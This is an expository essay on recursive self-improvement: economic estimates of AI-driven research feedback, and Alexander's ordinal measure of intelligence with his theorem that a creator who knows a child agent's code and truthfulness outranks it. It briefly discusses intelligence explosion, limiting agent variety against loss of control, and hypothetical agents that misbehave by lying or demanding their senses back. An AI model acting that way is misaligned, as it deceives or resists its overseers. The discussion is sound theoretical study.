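Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

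- The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so they set this at 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
- The effect of capability on research is the proportion by which one more point on the index raises research effort.

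The last quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To estimate its current value, Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers report that AI makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came with those 16 points, each point added about 9%. A tripling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about 85%, but research effort would have to triple to keep progress at the same rate.

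On these figures the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, but the inputs are uncertain enough to change that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also expect the effect per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate its present value. They cite Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In a July note on the paper, published by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's contributors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

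Other work from 2025 has not resolved the main uncertainties. Cunningham and colleagues report that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that past software progress was not self-sustaining without AI taking part in the research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got inconclusive results on whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly at larger scales, progress could slow once the supply of chips stops growing.

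An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing power needed for that stage by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They consider a lasting acceleration more likely in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all the abilities people value.

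In an August 2025 study, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, gave it 8%.

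## Measuring an agent by the ordinals it can name

Alexander scores an agent by the ordinals it can name, so judging his measure requires some idea of what ordinals are and what it takes to name one.

### Counting past the finite numbers

In a book with endlessly many chapters, each with endlessly many pages, we can number the chapters from 0 and the pages within each chapter from 0. The pages of chapter 0 are at places 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first page of chapter 1 comes after all of these, so no finite number can mark its place. Mathematicians call that place ω. The next page is at ω+1, and chapter 2 begins at ω·2. In general, page n of chapter m is at ω·m + n.

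Whatever comes directly after the whole book is at ω². A shelf of endlessly many such books leads to ω³, and repeating this step gives ω⁴, ω⁵ and so on. The first ordinal above all of these is ω^ω. Taller towers of powers follow, and ε₀ is the first ordinal above all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Starting from 0, one can write any ordinal below ε₀ with finitely many sums and powers of ω, but not ε₀ itself. There are also ordinals larger than ε₀.

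Although ordinals go up forever, any decreasing sequence of them ends after finitely many steps. Suppose a reader opens the book at page 5 of chapter 3 and only turns back. To get to chapter 2, she must land on a particular page of it, say page one million. She can then make at most a million more turns before she leaves that chapter, and in chapter 1 she must again land on a particular page. She must therefore reach the start of the book after finitely many turns, although no number fixed in advance limits how many.

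Any descending sequence of ordinals must also end, because every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and an endless descending sequence would have none. This property is called well-foundedness. Fractions don't have it, since the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on decreases forever.

### Programs that stand for ordinals

Alexander defines a program as an ordinal notation if everything it prints is an ordinal notation. He was looking for the essence of a machine that can write machines like itself. He defines the whole class at once because "a program that prints programs" allows the printed programs to be unable to write anything, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" has the same problem one generation later.

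A program that prints nothing meets this condition trivially, so the definition has a starting point even though it sounds circular. `End` stops at once, so it is a notation. `Print('End')` prints only `End`, so it is also a notation, as is `Print('Print('End')')`. A program that prints "Hello" is not a notation. Neither is a program that prints its own code, because Alexander takes the smallest class that fits the rule, which contains only programs that can be built up from those that print nothing.

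Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of everything it prints. `End` stands for 0, `Print('End')` for 1 and `Print('Print('End')')` for 2. To get past the finite numbers, one needs a loop:

```
Let X = 'End'
Repeat forever:
    Print(X)
    Let X = "Print('" + X + "')"
```

This program prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, so it stands for ω. A program stands for ω+1 if it prints the text of the loop and then stops. Suppose the first line is changed so that X starts as the text of the loop instead of `End`. The new program prints notations for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, so it stands for ω·2. Making the same change again, with the new program as the starting text, gives ω·3. A program that makes this change over and over and prints each loop it produces stands for ω².

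If we treat a program's outputs as its children, its ordinal is the generation rank of Kabamba and colleagues, extended past the finite numbers. `End` has rank 0, like the drill that makes only brackets. A factory that makes factories, which make more factories, and so on forever, would not be a notation, because every line of descent from a notation must end.

Recognising a notation can take real mathematical knowledge. Suppose a program prints `End`, then searches the even numbers from 4 upwards and prints "Hello" if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a notation only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

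### An agent left alone forever

Alexander measures idealized agents. In his thought experiment, someone commands an agent to list all the facts it knows in a restricted mathematical language, then immediately cuts off its senses. The language can express which numbers a program lists, which programs are notations (each program has a number) and what other agents know. The agent has forever to carry out the command, and it counts as knowing a fact if the fact eventually appears on its list.

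Alexander assumes that everything on the list is true and that some computer program could produce the same list. He also assumes that the agent's knowledge is closed under deduction, so an agent that knows A and knows that A implies B also knows B. No real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. A person who did would know, just from the rules of chess, whether White can force a win.

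Real agents might also misbehave. Alexander imagines one that declares 1 = 0 out of spite, one that never says anything and one that demands its senses back. His measure applies only to agents that behave, and these can use what they learned before their isolation. If an agent remembers a mathematics professor saying that ε₀ is an ordinal, and trusts the professor, it may list a notation for ε₀. Its score can therefore depend on when the experiment takes place.

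An agent's ordinal intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. For example, agent A knows that `End` is a notation and that putting any notation inside a `Print` command gives another. A will list notations for 0, 1, 2 and every other finite number, but never one for ω, so its ordinal intelligence is ω.

Agent B knows all this and also knows that the loop above is a notation. It can wrap the loop in any number of nested `Print` commands, which gives it ω+1, ω+2 and so on, so its score is ω·2. Telling B that ω+5 has a notation would not raise its score, because B can deduce that. But if B learned the general rule that starting the loop with *any* notation gives another notation, it would also reach ω·2, ω·3, ω·4 and so on, and its score would rise to ω².

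An agent has to know that a program is a notation. Merely printing the program is not enough, because a machine that prints every possible text will eventually print every notation, mixed in with programs that are not notations.

No agent can name every computable ordinal, meaning every ordinal that has a notation. Let P be a program that prints exactly the notations the agent will ever list. Such a program exists because a machine could produce the agent's list. Since the agent is truthful, everything P prints is a notation, so P is a notation too. P stands for the agent's score, which is the smallest ordinal above all those the agent can name. The agent might be able to write P, but it can't know that P is a notation, because then it would list P and its score would be higher than it is. Another agent might know that P is a notation, and Alexander's theorem about parents and children depends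 on that possibility.

### Why naming ordinals might take intelligence

Anyone can get from ω to ω+1, ω+2 and ω+3 by repeating one trick. Getting to ω·2 requires noticing the repetition and replacing it with a loop. After ω·3 and ω·4, another pattern appears, and getting to ω² requires a program that writes loops. Alexander says that these steps use pattern-matching, generalization and creativity, which he considers core components of intelligence. He conjectures that each leap beyond all earlier techniques takes strictly more intelligence than the ones before it. He suggests observing people's brain activity while they write such programs, to see how it varies with the size of the ordinal.

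He also argues for the conjecture. An agent that reached an ordinal by some technique can apply that technique again. So if some agents that know this ordinal can't reach a larger one, reaching it must require a fact or technique they lack, and somebody has to invent it.

Gregory Chaitin, whose theorem limits what a closed line can prove about complexity, had a related idea. In the field Chaitin calls metabiology, randomly mutating programs stand in for organisms, and a program that names a larger whole number is fitter. The simplest version, described in Inference, has one program at a time, and a mutation survives only if the new program calculates a bigger number. Alexander quotes Chaitin's suggestion to use ordinals instead, "and the larger the ordinal, the fitter the organism". In such a model, a lucky mutation could let a child outrank its parent. But, as with Ashby's homeostat, something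 has to supply the test, and no program can correctly decide for every mutant whether it is an ordinal notation.

### Scores based on rewards and predictions

Legg and Hutter's measure, which scores agents between 0 and 1, looks at what an agent does instead of what it knows. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they set out to find a measure that would work for systems as different as monkeys and learning algorithms. At each step the agent acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. The score is

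Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer counts about a millionth as much.

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objects that this gives the most credit for simple environments, which are usually easy. He also objects that rewards count from the first step, whereas we give people time to learn before we judge them.

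Hibbard's alternative is a guessing game. In each round, the agent and an opponent called an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The agent tries to match the evader's digit, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The agent counts as having learned to predict the evader if, from some round on, it is never wrong. Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by how much computing time they may use. An agent's score is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

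An agent can master a whole level in a simpler version, where evaders have at most m internal states. There are finitely many such evaders, so the agent can list them all. It plays whatever the first evader left on the list would play, and crosses off any evader whose choices differ from those it sees. Each wrong prediction eliminates the evader it was following, so it can lose only finitely many rounds. In this version, Hibbard also records how many rounds the agent needs, so the faster learner of two agents at the same level scores higher. No agent of this kind masters every level, because a big enough evader can simulate it and choose the opposite digit.

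Alexander compares an intelligence measure to a ladder, and says that a good ladder has, for each agent, a rung that agent can't reach. On the version of Hibbard's ladder that uses computing time, agents with fast-growing running times can climb every rung, so they all tie. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) extends the ladder by labelling its rungs with ordinals.

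One of their extensions uses the fast-growing hierarchy. Level 0 is the function n + 1. Each later finite level starts with n and applies the previous level n times, so level 1 is 2n and level 2 is n·2ⁿ. Level ω at n equals level n at n. When n is 3, this value already has about 121 million digits. Because larger ordinals give faster-growing functions, finding a very fast-growing computable function is largely a matter of naming a large ordinal. Alexander thinks that answers to this problem might span much of the range of mathematical intelligence.

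But an ordinal scale can be just as arbitrary as a numerical one. Alexander and Hibbard also use a slow-growing hierarchy, which roughly replaces ω with n, so that ω² becomes n² and ω^ω becomes nⁿ. Suppose an agent learns to predict every evader that takes fewer than n² steps in round n, but fails against one that takes exactly n² steps. It scores ω² on the slow-growing scale and 1 on the fast-growing scale.

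Ordinal intelligence more closely resembles a measure from proof theory, the branch of logic that studies what mathematical theories can prove. Logicians measure a theory's strength by how far up the ordinals it can prove well-foundedness, which means that no descending sequence goes on forever. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for the ordinals below any given ordinal smaller than ε₀, but not for all the ordinals below ε₀ itself, so its strength is ε₀. Alexander notes that his measure is similar but applies to an agent instead of a theory.

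### Ordinals or ordinary numbers?

Alexander's first argument for ordinals used the example of a master agent that stays ahead of an endless series of ever better sub-agents. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) extends the argument to any endless rising series that has something ranked above every member. Real numbers can't score such a series correctly if each step up must add at least some fixed amount.

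Some algorithms do form such a series. Those with running times of n, n², n³ and so on are each significantly slower than the last, and one with a running time of 2ⁿ is slower than all of them. Alexander and Hibbard prove that no real-valued score without an upper limit can always give faster-growing functions higher scores. If there are functions that score above 1, 2, 3 and so on, one can build a function that outgrows them all, and its score would have to exceed every whole number, which no real number does.

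It is less clear whether agents form such a series, and Alexander says only that it is plausible. If they do, he thinks he has met a challenge from Legg and Hutter, who complained that nobody could explain what was wrong with measuring intelligence by real numbers.

Real numbers can still order such a series correctly if the gaps between scores shrink. For example, the sub-agents could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the master agent could score 1. Alexander points out that the sub-agents would then seem to show diminishing returns, and that small measurement errors would eventually hide the differences between them. Some apparent slowdowns in the growth of intelligence could in principle be artefacts of this kind.

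This also limits how much the choice of ordinals can matter. There are only as many computer programs as whole numbers, so we can give each program a real number that preserves its ordinal ranking exactly. The one-step claim depends only on rankings, so a proof that a child ranks below its parent would be just as good or bad with real numbers. Ordinals do make it obvious that the rankings can't go down forever.

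### What the score leaves out

Alexander agrees with the obvious objection that intelligence has many dimensions, but says that this is also true of people and psychologists still study IQ. He doesn't claim that his measure is the only true one, and he would accept a name like "mathematical-knowledge level" because his theorems would hold under any name.

The AI researcher Pei Wang argued in 2007 that an intelligent system is much more than a set of mathematical facts. Alexander agrees, but replies that mathematical knowledge is at least one important part of intelligence. It can be a very small part, though. Samuel's checkers program knew no ordinal notations, so its ordinal intelligence was 0 both before and after it learned to beat Samuel.

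Alexander grants that an agent could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, but he says he is concerned with agents of broad ability, which should be able to attempt any well-defined task, including naming ordinals. Since some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals, he suggests that the command could include the definition. His answer shows that the test is fair to such agents, but it doesn't show that their scores predict how well they do at anything else.

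He does describe tasks in which ordinals would matter. In one, pressing a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives ω on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two, and nothing on other presses. A reward of ω is worth any finite wait. An agent that treats ω as a million will press the blue button at first, but after the reward on press 1,048,576, the next one is more than a million presses away, so the red button will look better. Alexander suggests that an agent can only understand environments whose rewards involve ordinals it comprehends. But hardly any practical task offers infinite rewards, so this does little to connect the score with ordinary competence.

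Because the agents have unlimited time, their speed doesn't affect their scores. This fits Chalmers's and Hutter's view that speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent. But unlimited time also lets a dull mathematician prove everything a brilliant one could from the same axioms, by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each. This takes no creativity, so the pattern-spotting that people need to reach ω² may play no part in an idealized agent's score.

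Exhaustive search can't take an agent beyond what its axioms support, and coming up with a sound new axiom may well take creativity. But the score doesn't distinguish an agent that invented an axiom from one that was given it. If a programmer gives an agent only the fact that a certain program for ε₀ is a notation, the agent scores ε₀ + 1. An agent that can work out notations for every ordinal below ε₀, but not for ε₀, scores only ε₀. Alexander says that his ladder avoids a familiar problem with IQ tests, that someone can always design an otherwise unintelligent program to get a top score. No program can climb the whole ladder, but for any given rung, someone could write an unintelligent program that scores above it.

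An agent might learn a great deal of mathematics without changing its score. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that adding true statements of ordinary arithmetic to a reasonably strong theory leaves its proof-theoretic ordinal unchanged. If agents are like theories in this respect, an agent could learn the answer to every question about whole numbers, including whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and still have the same score.

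The measure is therefore best understood as one way to gauge the strength of the mathematical assumptions an agent correctly accepts. Those assumptions limit what the agent can ever prove, but a child with weaker assumptions than its parent could still find proofs in an afternoon that would take its parent a million years.

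## The proof that a creator outranks a child it knows to be truthful

No truthful agent can know that the program listing all of its own notations is itself a notation, but another agent can, and the agent that wrote the first one's code seems best placed to know it. Alexander turned this observation into a theorem that ranks parents above their children.

Let X be the parent and Y the child. The theorem has six conditions:

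- Both agents are truthful, so everything they count as knowledge is true.
- Both are mechanical, which means that some program could list everything the agent knows.
- X knows whatever follows from the things it knows.
- X knows the rule that a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation.
- X knows Y's code.
- X knows that Y is truthful.

Alexander says that X totally endorses Y when X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. If all six conditions hold, X's ordinal intelligence is strictly higher than Y's.

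Requiring the parent to know that its child is truthful is a strict condition, because agents can know only what is true. A parent that trusts an unreliable child doesn't endorse it in this sense. Alexander points out that such a parent may repeat the child's false claims about notations, in which case the parent isn't truthful either and the theorem doesn't cover it. The condition about ordinals is much less strict, because X has to know the rule about notations but could have learned it as a fact about an unexplained word.

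### The proof

1. X knows Y's code. It can therefore write a program P that prints exactly the programs Y would list as notations if it spent eternity listing them. X knows that this is what P prints.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that every program Y lists as a notation really is one. X therefore knows that everything P prints is a notation.
3. By the rule about notations, X knows that P is a notation.
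4. P stands for the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs it prints. Since P prints the notations Y knows, that ordinal is Y's ordinal intelligence.
5. X therefore knows a notation for Y's ordinal intelligence. X's own score is higher than every ordinal for which it knows a notation, so it is higher than Y's.

The first three steps can also be written in symbols. O(p) means "p is a notation", K(p) means "Y knows that p is a notation", and W is the set of programs that P prints. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that K(p) → O(p) for every p. X also knows Y's code, so it knows that K(p) ↔ p ∈ W for every p. It follows that p ∈ W → O(p) for every p, which is what the rule requires for O(P).

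For example, if Y can list notations only for the finite numbers, P stands for ω. To get this notation, X needs only Y's code and the knowledge that Y is truthful. It doesn't have to notice any pattern in the programs Y lists. If X can also wrap P in nested `Print` commands, it reaches ω+1, ω+2 and so on. A parent that can do this outranks any child it endorses by at least ω.

Alexander describes how X could write P, which contains a simulation of Y, without ever running it. X first writes a general program that takes any agent's code, simulates that agent waking up in an empty room with the command to list notations forever, and prints whatever the agent lists. X then pastes in Y's code, which is quick even if simulating one minute of Y's thought would take X a century.

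### What the proof uses

These conditions are stronger than necessary. X might doubt Y's opinions about chess, history and most of mathematics, as long as X knows that Y is right about notations. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) proves the theorem in roughly this form, for mathematical theories instead of agents. X must be truthful, but it doesn't have to know that it is.

The proof also never uses the fact that X created Y. A stranger who knew Y's code and knew that Y was truthful would outrank Y too, and a child that knew the same things about its parent would outrank its parent. Creation matters only because an agent that writes another is likely to know what it wrote. A parent and child can't totally endorse each other, since each would then outrank the other.

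The converse of the theorem is false. An agent can outrank another without endorsing it.

If X can follow the steps of a program, it also has an advantage over Y that doesn't depend on ordinals. X can run the program that lists Y's knowledge and accept each fact that appears, because it knows Y is truthful. Given unlimited time, X learns everything Y knows. X also knows that P is a notation, which Y can't know. But this advantage could be useless in any contest with a deadline.

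### Why endorsement cannot continue forever

Alexander's corollary is that if every agent in a line knows the rule about notations and totally endorses the next agent, the line must end. By the theorem, each agent scores lower than the one before, and a descending sequence of ordinals always ends.

People who think ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence still have to accept the corollary, because it concerns only what agents know about one another. The ordinal scores appear in its proof but not in the result. Ordinals play the same role in the hydra game, which the mathematicians Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris described in 1982. A player cuts heads off a branching monster, the hydra, which grows copies of the part next to the cut, more each time. The hydra may grow enormous, but it always dies after finitely many cuts, whatever the player does. The proof gives each hydra an ordinal that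 goes down with every cut, even when the number of heads goes up, and it is valid whether or not that ordinal measures how dangerous the hydra is.

Alexander compares a line of agents to the hydra. The line may seem to improve for a while, because children may be faster and better at practical problems than their parents, but he argues that its members' knowledge must degenerate unless they get outside help. The proof shows a decline in the ordinals for which they know notations. It gives no reason to expect them to get worse at chess or engineering.

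The corollary also sets no numerical limit on the length of a line. Scores can drop from ω to any finite number, such as a million, and then fall by one in each generation. Agents that understand the `Print` command never have finite scores, and their scores must fall by at least ω in each generation, but the length of their lines has no numerical limit either. For example, an agent that scores ω² could have a child that scores ω·1,000,000, whose descendants' scores then drop by ω at a time for almost a million generations.

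In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander shows that for any well-founded order that a program can list, the members of a family arranged in that order can know one another's exact codes and know that every member below them is truthful. In some of these orders, a single member has chains of every finite length below it.

The corollary is therefore a weak objection to an intelligence explosion for someone who rejects the ordinal measure. Chalmers thought that a hundred generations might be enough, and a line of endorsement can last far longer than that. Even when it ends, the last agent can create children, although it won't know both their code and their truthfulness. The theorem itself is a much stronger objection, since it applies to the first child, but only for those who accept the measure.

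### Why no agent can endorse itself

The logician William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that an idealized agent of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. In Alexander's terms, no agent can totally endorse itself. This section's theorem gives a short proof of this for agents that know the rule about notations. If X endorsed itself, the theorem would apply with X in place of Y, and X's score would be higher than itself, which is impossible. Older proofs of Reinhardt's result assume that the agent can do arithmetic, but Alexander notes that a version of this proof doesn't.

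An agent can know either of these things without the other. Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson later proved, that an agent can know that it is truthful and that it is *some* program, as long as it doesn't know which one. Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, adds that a truthful agent can learn that it is truthful and remain so if its other knowledge is "generic" in a technical sense.

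Alexander (2013) constructs the opposite sort of agent in *A machine that knows its own code*. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms, including the statement that program n lists exactly what the agent knows. This statement is almost certainly false for a number chosen at random, but Kleene's theorem about programs and their own code guarantees that for some n, program n does list everything that follows from the axioms mentioning n. The agent with those axioms knows its own code, and everything it knows is true, but it can't know that everything it knows is true.

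An agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, and the copy will have the same score as the original. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the parent doesn't know that its copy is truthful. If it did, it would also know that it was truthful itself, which Reinhardt's result rules out for an agent that knows its own code.

An agent that knows its own truthfulness could copy itself as von Neumann's machine does, but it couldn't know that the description it copied was of itself. Either way, a line of exact copies can continue forever without any decline in score, though no member of the line totally endorses the next.

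### Endless chains of theories

Logicians have constructed infinite descending chains that look like counterexamples to the corollary. The chains consist of theories rather than agents. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything they prove, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes a modest amount of arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. But a theory can often prove that a weaker one is consistent.

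Walsh (2021) reports in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that such sequences exist. Walsh adds that all known examples rely on self-reference and other logical tricks. The theories mathematicians use in practice never seem to form such a sequence, and nobody has fully explained why.

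These chains don't contradict the corollary, because consistency is much weaker than truthfulness. A consistent theory can still prove false statements. If a theory proves only that the next one is consistent, it can't conclude that the programs the next one counts as notations really are notations, so the second step of Alexander's proof fails.

Saul Kripke and Albert Visser constructed infinite descending chains that involve truth, which need a different answer. Alexander replies that these constructions work only for languages weaker than his agents' language, which can express the statement that a program is an ordinal notation.

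In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander shows that if the language has no word for notations, there are endless descending lines of true theories in which each one includes the next one's code and the statement that the next one is true. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were no such lines. Then an order would be well-founded exactly when a family of true theories could be arranged along it, with each including such statements about the theories below it. Arithmetic with an added word for arithmetical truth can express the claim that such a family exists, so it could define which orders are well-founded. Logicians know that it can't, so an endless line must exist, although the proof doesn't produce one.

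The corollary depends on the rule about notations, even though the rule looks harmless. If every member of such an endless line adopted the rule and also trusted the next member's conclusions about notations, some of them would end up with false beliefs.

*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) investigates how much each theory can prove about the next before endless chains become impossible. The table gives a typical claim for each case, assuming the theories are reliable about claims of that type.

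| What each theory proves about the next | Can the chain be endless? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent. | Yes |
| If it proves that a program stops on every input, the program does. | Yes |
| If it proves that a program prints each number only finitely often, the program does. | Not if a program can list the theories |
| If it proves that an order is well-founded, the order is. | No |

The result in the last row is close to Alexander's corollary, since being right about notations also means being right about well-foundedness. The result applies to theories that include ACA₀, a standard system that deals with numbers and sets of numbers.

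The proof uses Gödel's theorem instead of ordinals. Suppose we add to ACA₀ the axiom that an endless chain of this kind exists. Removing the first theory from the chain leaves another endless chain. Because the first theory is reliable and proves that the second is reliable too, the existence of this shorter chain is consistent with ACA₀. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the added axiom must be false.

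The third row also matters for machines that build machines. If the agents in a closed line make no random choices, a program can list the whole line by running it. Suppose that each agent can reason about the next one's code and knows that the next one is right about arithmetic. Pakhomov and Walsh's result then suggests that the line must end, even if none of the agents has heard of ordinal notations. (The endless lines in Alexander's indirect proof can escape this result because no program lists their members in descending order.)

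Since chains of the last type always end, every theory in them has a rank, which Pakhomov and Walsh call its reflection rank. For theories somewhat stronger than ACA₀, they prove that this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, a measure of a theory's strength that resembles ordinal intelligence. In *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021), they describe the result as connecting two distinct topics in proof theory.

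Trusting another theory can also require a big increase in strength. ACA₀ has a proof-theoretic ordinal of ε₀. Adding the axiom that ACA₀ is reliable about well-foundedness raises this to ε₁, the next ordinal α after ε₀ for which ω^α = α. That increase is far larger than ω, the minimum by which a parent outranks a child it endorses.

### From the theorem to skepticism

In 2019, Alexander used the theorem to argue for skepticism about an intelligence explosion. If X designs Y, he reasons, then X presumably knows Y's code. If X wants Y to be highly intelligent, it should design Y not to believe false mathematics. X would then know that Y's mathematical knowledge is truthful, and so would totally endorse Y. By the theorem, X outranks Y, so not even the first step of an explosion can take place. This argument applies to real designers only if they know as much about their creations as X does.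 Alexander concludes only that an explosion, "if not ruled out, is at least not a foregone conclusion" of sufficiently advanced AI.

He also considers the objection that Y can learn from the world after its creation. At any moment, Y has made only finitely many observations, so someone could tell X exactly what they were. X could then again endorse Y and outrank it.

This reply shows that Y can't outrank a parent that endorses it and has access to all its experience, but it doesn't rule out Y outranking X as X was when it created Y. If a mathematician teaches Y a powerful new axiom, Y may well surpass X, and X can only catch up by hearing about the lesson. The argument is therefore much stronger for lines of agents that get no outside input than for agents that go on learning.

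### The Knight–Darwin law and children with two parents

A year later, Alexander restated the corollary as a law about populations, modelled on the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which is named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin. Darwin held that no organism fertilises itself for an endless series of generations. Even a plant that normally keeps its pollen enclosed will occasionally cross with another, for instance after a storm damages the part that shields the pollen. In Alexander's version, there can't be an infinite sequence of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next.

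His law for machines is that there can't be an infinite sequence of truthful agents in which each agent creates the next, knows the next one's code, and knows that it is truthful. If every parent knows its child is truthful, and an agent that creates a child alone always knows the child's code, then an infinite sequence must include some children with more than one parent.

The two laws have the same form, but that is weak evidence that they have anything else in common. Biologists explain the value of crossing partly by the harmful mutations that build up without it, and these play no role in Alexander's proof. His law for machines depends entirely on the theorem, so it would be just as well supported if Darwin had been wrong about plants.

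Random choices don't get around the theorem. Suppose X tosses a coin 20 times while building Y, so that Y is one of about a million possible agents and X doesn't know which. If X knows that Y is truthful, it must know that every candidate is truthful, because otherwise Y might be one of the untruthful ones. X also knows the code of every candidate, so it outranks all of them, including Y. Ashby's method of random variation and selection can still produce a child that outranks its parent, but only if the parent could not have known in advance that all the candidates were truthful.

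Collaboration creates an exception. Suppose X and X′ build Y together, and each writes part of Y's code and keeps it secret from the other. If they trust each other, both may know that Y is truthful, but neither knows Y's full code. The theorem then doesn't apply to either parent, so Y may outrank them both, though the argument doesn't show that it will.

The exception is odd because Y is the same agent whether or not its parents keep their secrets. Suppose Y outranks X, and X′ then shows X the missing code. If X still knows that Y is truthful, X now totally endorses Y, and X's score rises above Y's. Secrecy therefore only keeps X from learning enough to outrank Y, without making Y more intelligent. This fits the reading of ordinal intelligence as a measure of the assumptions an agent correctly accepts.

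The limit applies again if both parents descend from the same agent. Suppose X₀ created X and X′ single-handedly and knows the code and truthfulness of both. Alexander argues that X₀ could then outrank Y too, even if Y surpasses both its parents, provided X₀ can infer Y's code and truthfulness from theirs.

He leaves open how the intelligence of later generations depends on the first AIs that people build. The same reasoning suggests a partial answer for a closed population with several founders. An observer who knows every founder's code, and knows that every founder is truthful, could work out the code of any descendant, or of every possible descendant if the agents toss coins. If the parents always know that their children are truthful, the observer knows it too, and so outranks the whole population. No member of the population has to know as much as this observer, so descendants can outrank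 all the founders, but there is still an ordinal that none of them can pass without outside information.

Alexander draws two tentative lessons for AI research. If people want robust AI, they might build a wide variety of agents that can create children together. If they fear losing control of AI, they might limit the variety, or even build only one agent, since the law would then constrain how it could reproduce. That would be poor protection by itself, because the agent's line of descendants could still continue for a very long time and improve at practical tasks.

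## Whether real creators meet the conditions of the proof

Alexander's theorem can also be read as a limit on what a parent can know about its child. If a truthful child ranks at least as high as its truthful parent, and the parent can reason about notations, then the parent either doesn't know the child's code or doesn't know that the child is truthful. On this reading, improvement is still possible, but the parent can't know both of these things about a child that matches or outranks it.

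As an example of this trade, suppose a parent knows notations for all the ordinals below ε₀ and no others, so it scores ε₀. Let E be a program that prints notations for ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The parent can verify any single output of E, but it can't prove that all of them are notations. It suspects they are, so it writes a child that knows everything the parent knows, plus the axiom that E is a notation. The axiom is true, so the child is truthful, and it scores at least ε₀ + 1, which is more than its parent.

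The parent wrote the child and knows its code. But the parent can't know that the child is truthful. If it did, it could reason that E must be a notation because the child counts it as one, and the parent's own score would then be above ε₀. The parent has only a record of successful checks. Another program could print the same first million outputs as E and then print "Hello". That program would pass the same million checks, and a child that accepted it as a notation would believe something false.

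### Climbing by adding axioms

Any truthful agent that has a copy of its own code can create a truthful child that outranks it. Some program P prints exactly the notations that the agent will ever list. P is itself a notation, but the agent can't know this. It can still write a child that knows everything the agent knows and also has the axiom that P is a notation.

The child can then do the same for its own child. So the one-step and every-step claims are both true by Alexander's own measure, even in a closed line, provided parents are willing to create children they can't certify. In such a line, each child can certify its parent instead, since it knows the parent's code and knows that the parent is right about notations.

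Alan Turing studied a similar process in 1939, using theories instead of agents. He started with a theory of arithmetic, added the axiom that it is consistent, then added the axiom that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on. The process can continue past all the finite stages by pooling their axioms, so the stages are numbered with ordinals. Turing considered true statements of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical check", which include Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. He proved that for each such statement, some sequence of theories proves it just after the first infinite stage. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that if each stage adds a stronger axiom than consistency, such sequences can prove every truth of arithmetic.

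This doesn't provide a way to discover all of arithmetic. To get past the finite stages, somebody has to choose a program that lists them, and many programs seem to do so. The one in Turing's proof is an ordinal notation only if the statement to be proved is true. So anyone who doesn't know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true doesn't know whether the program for that conjecture is safe to use.

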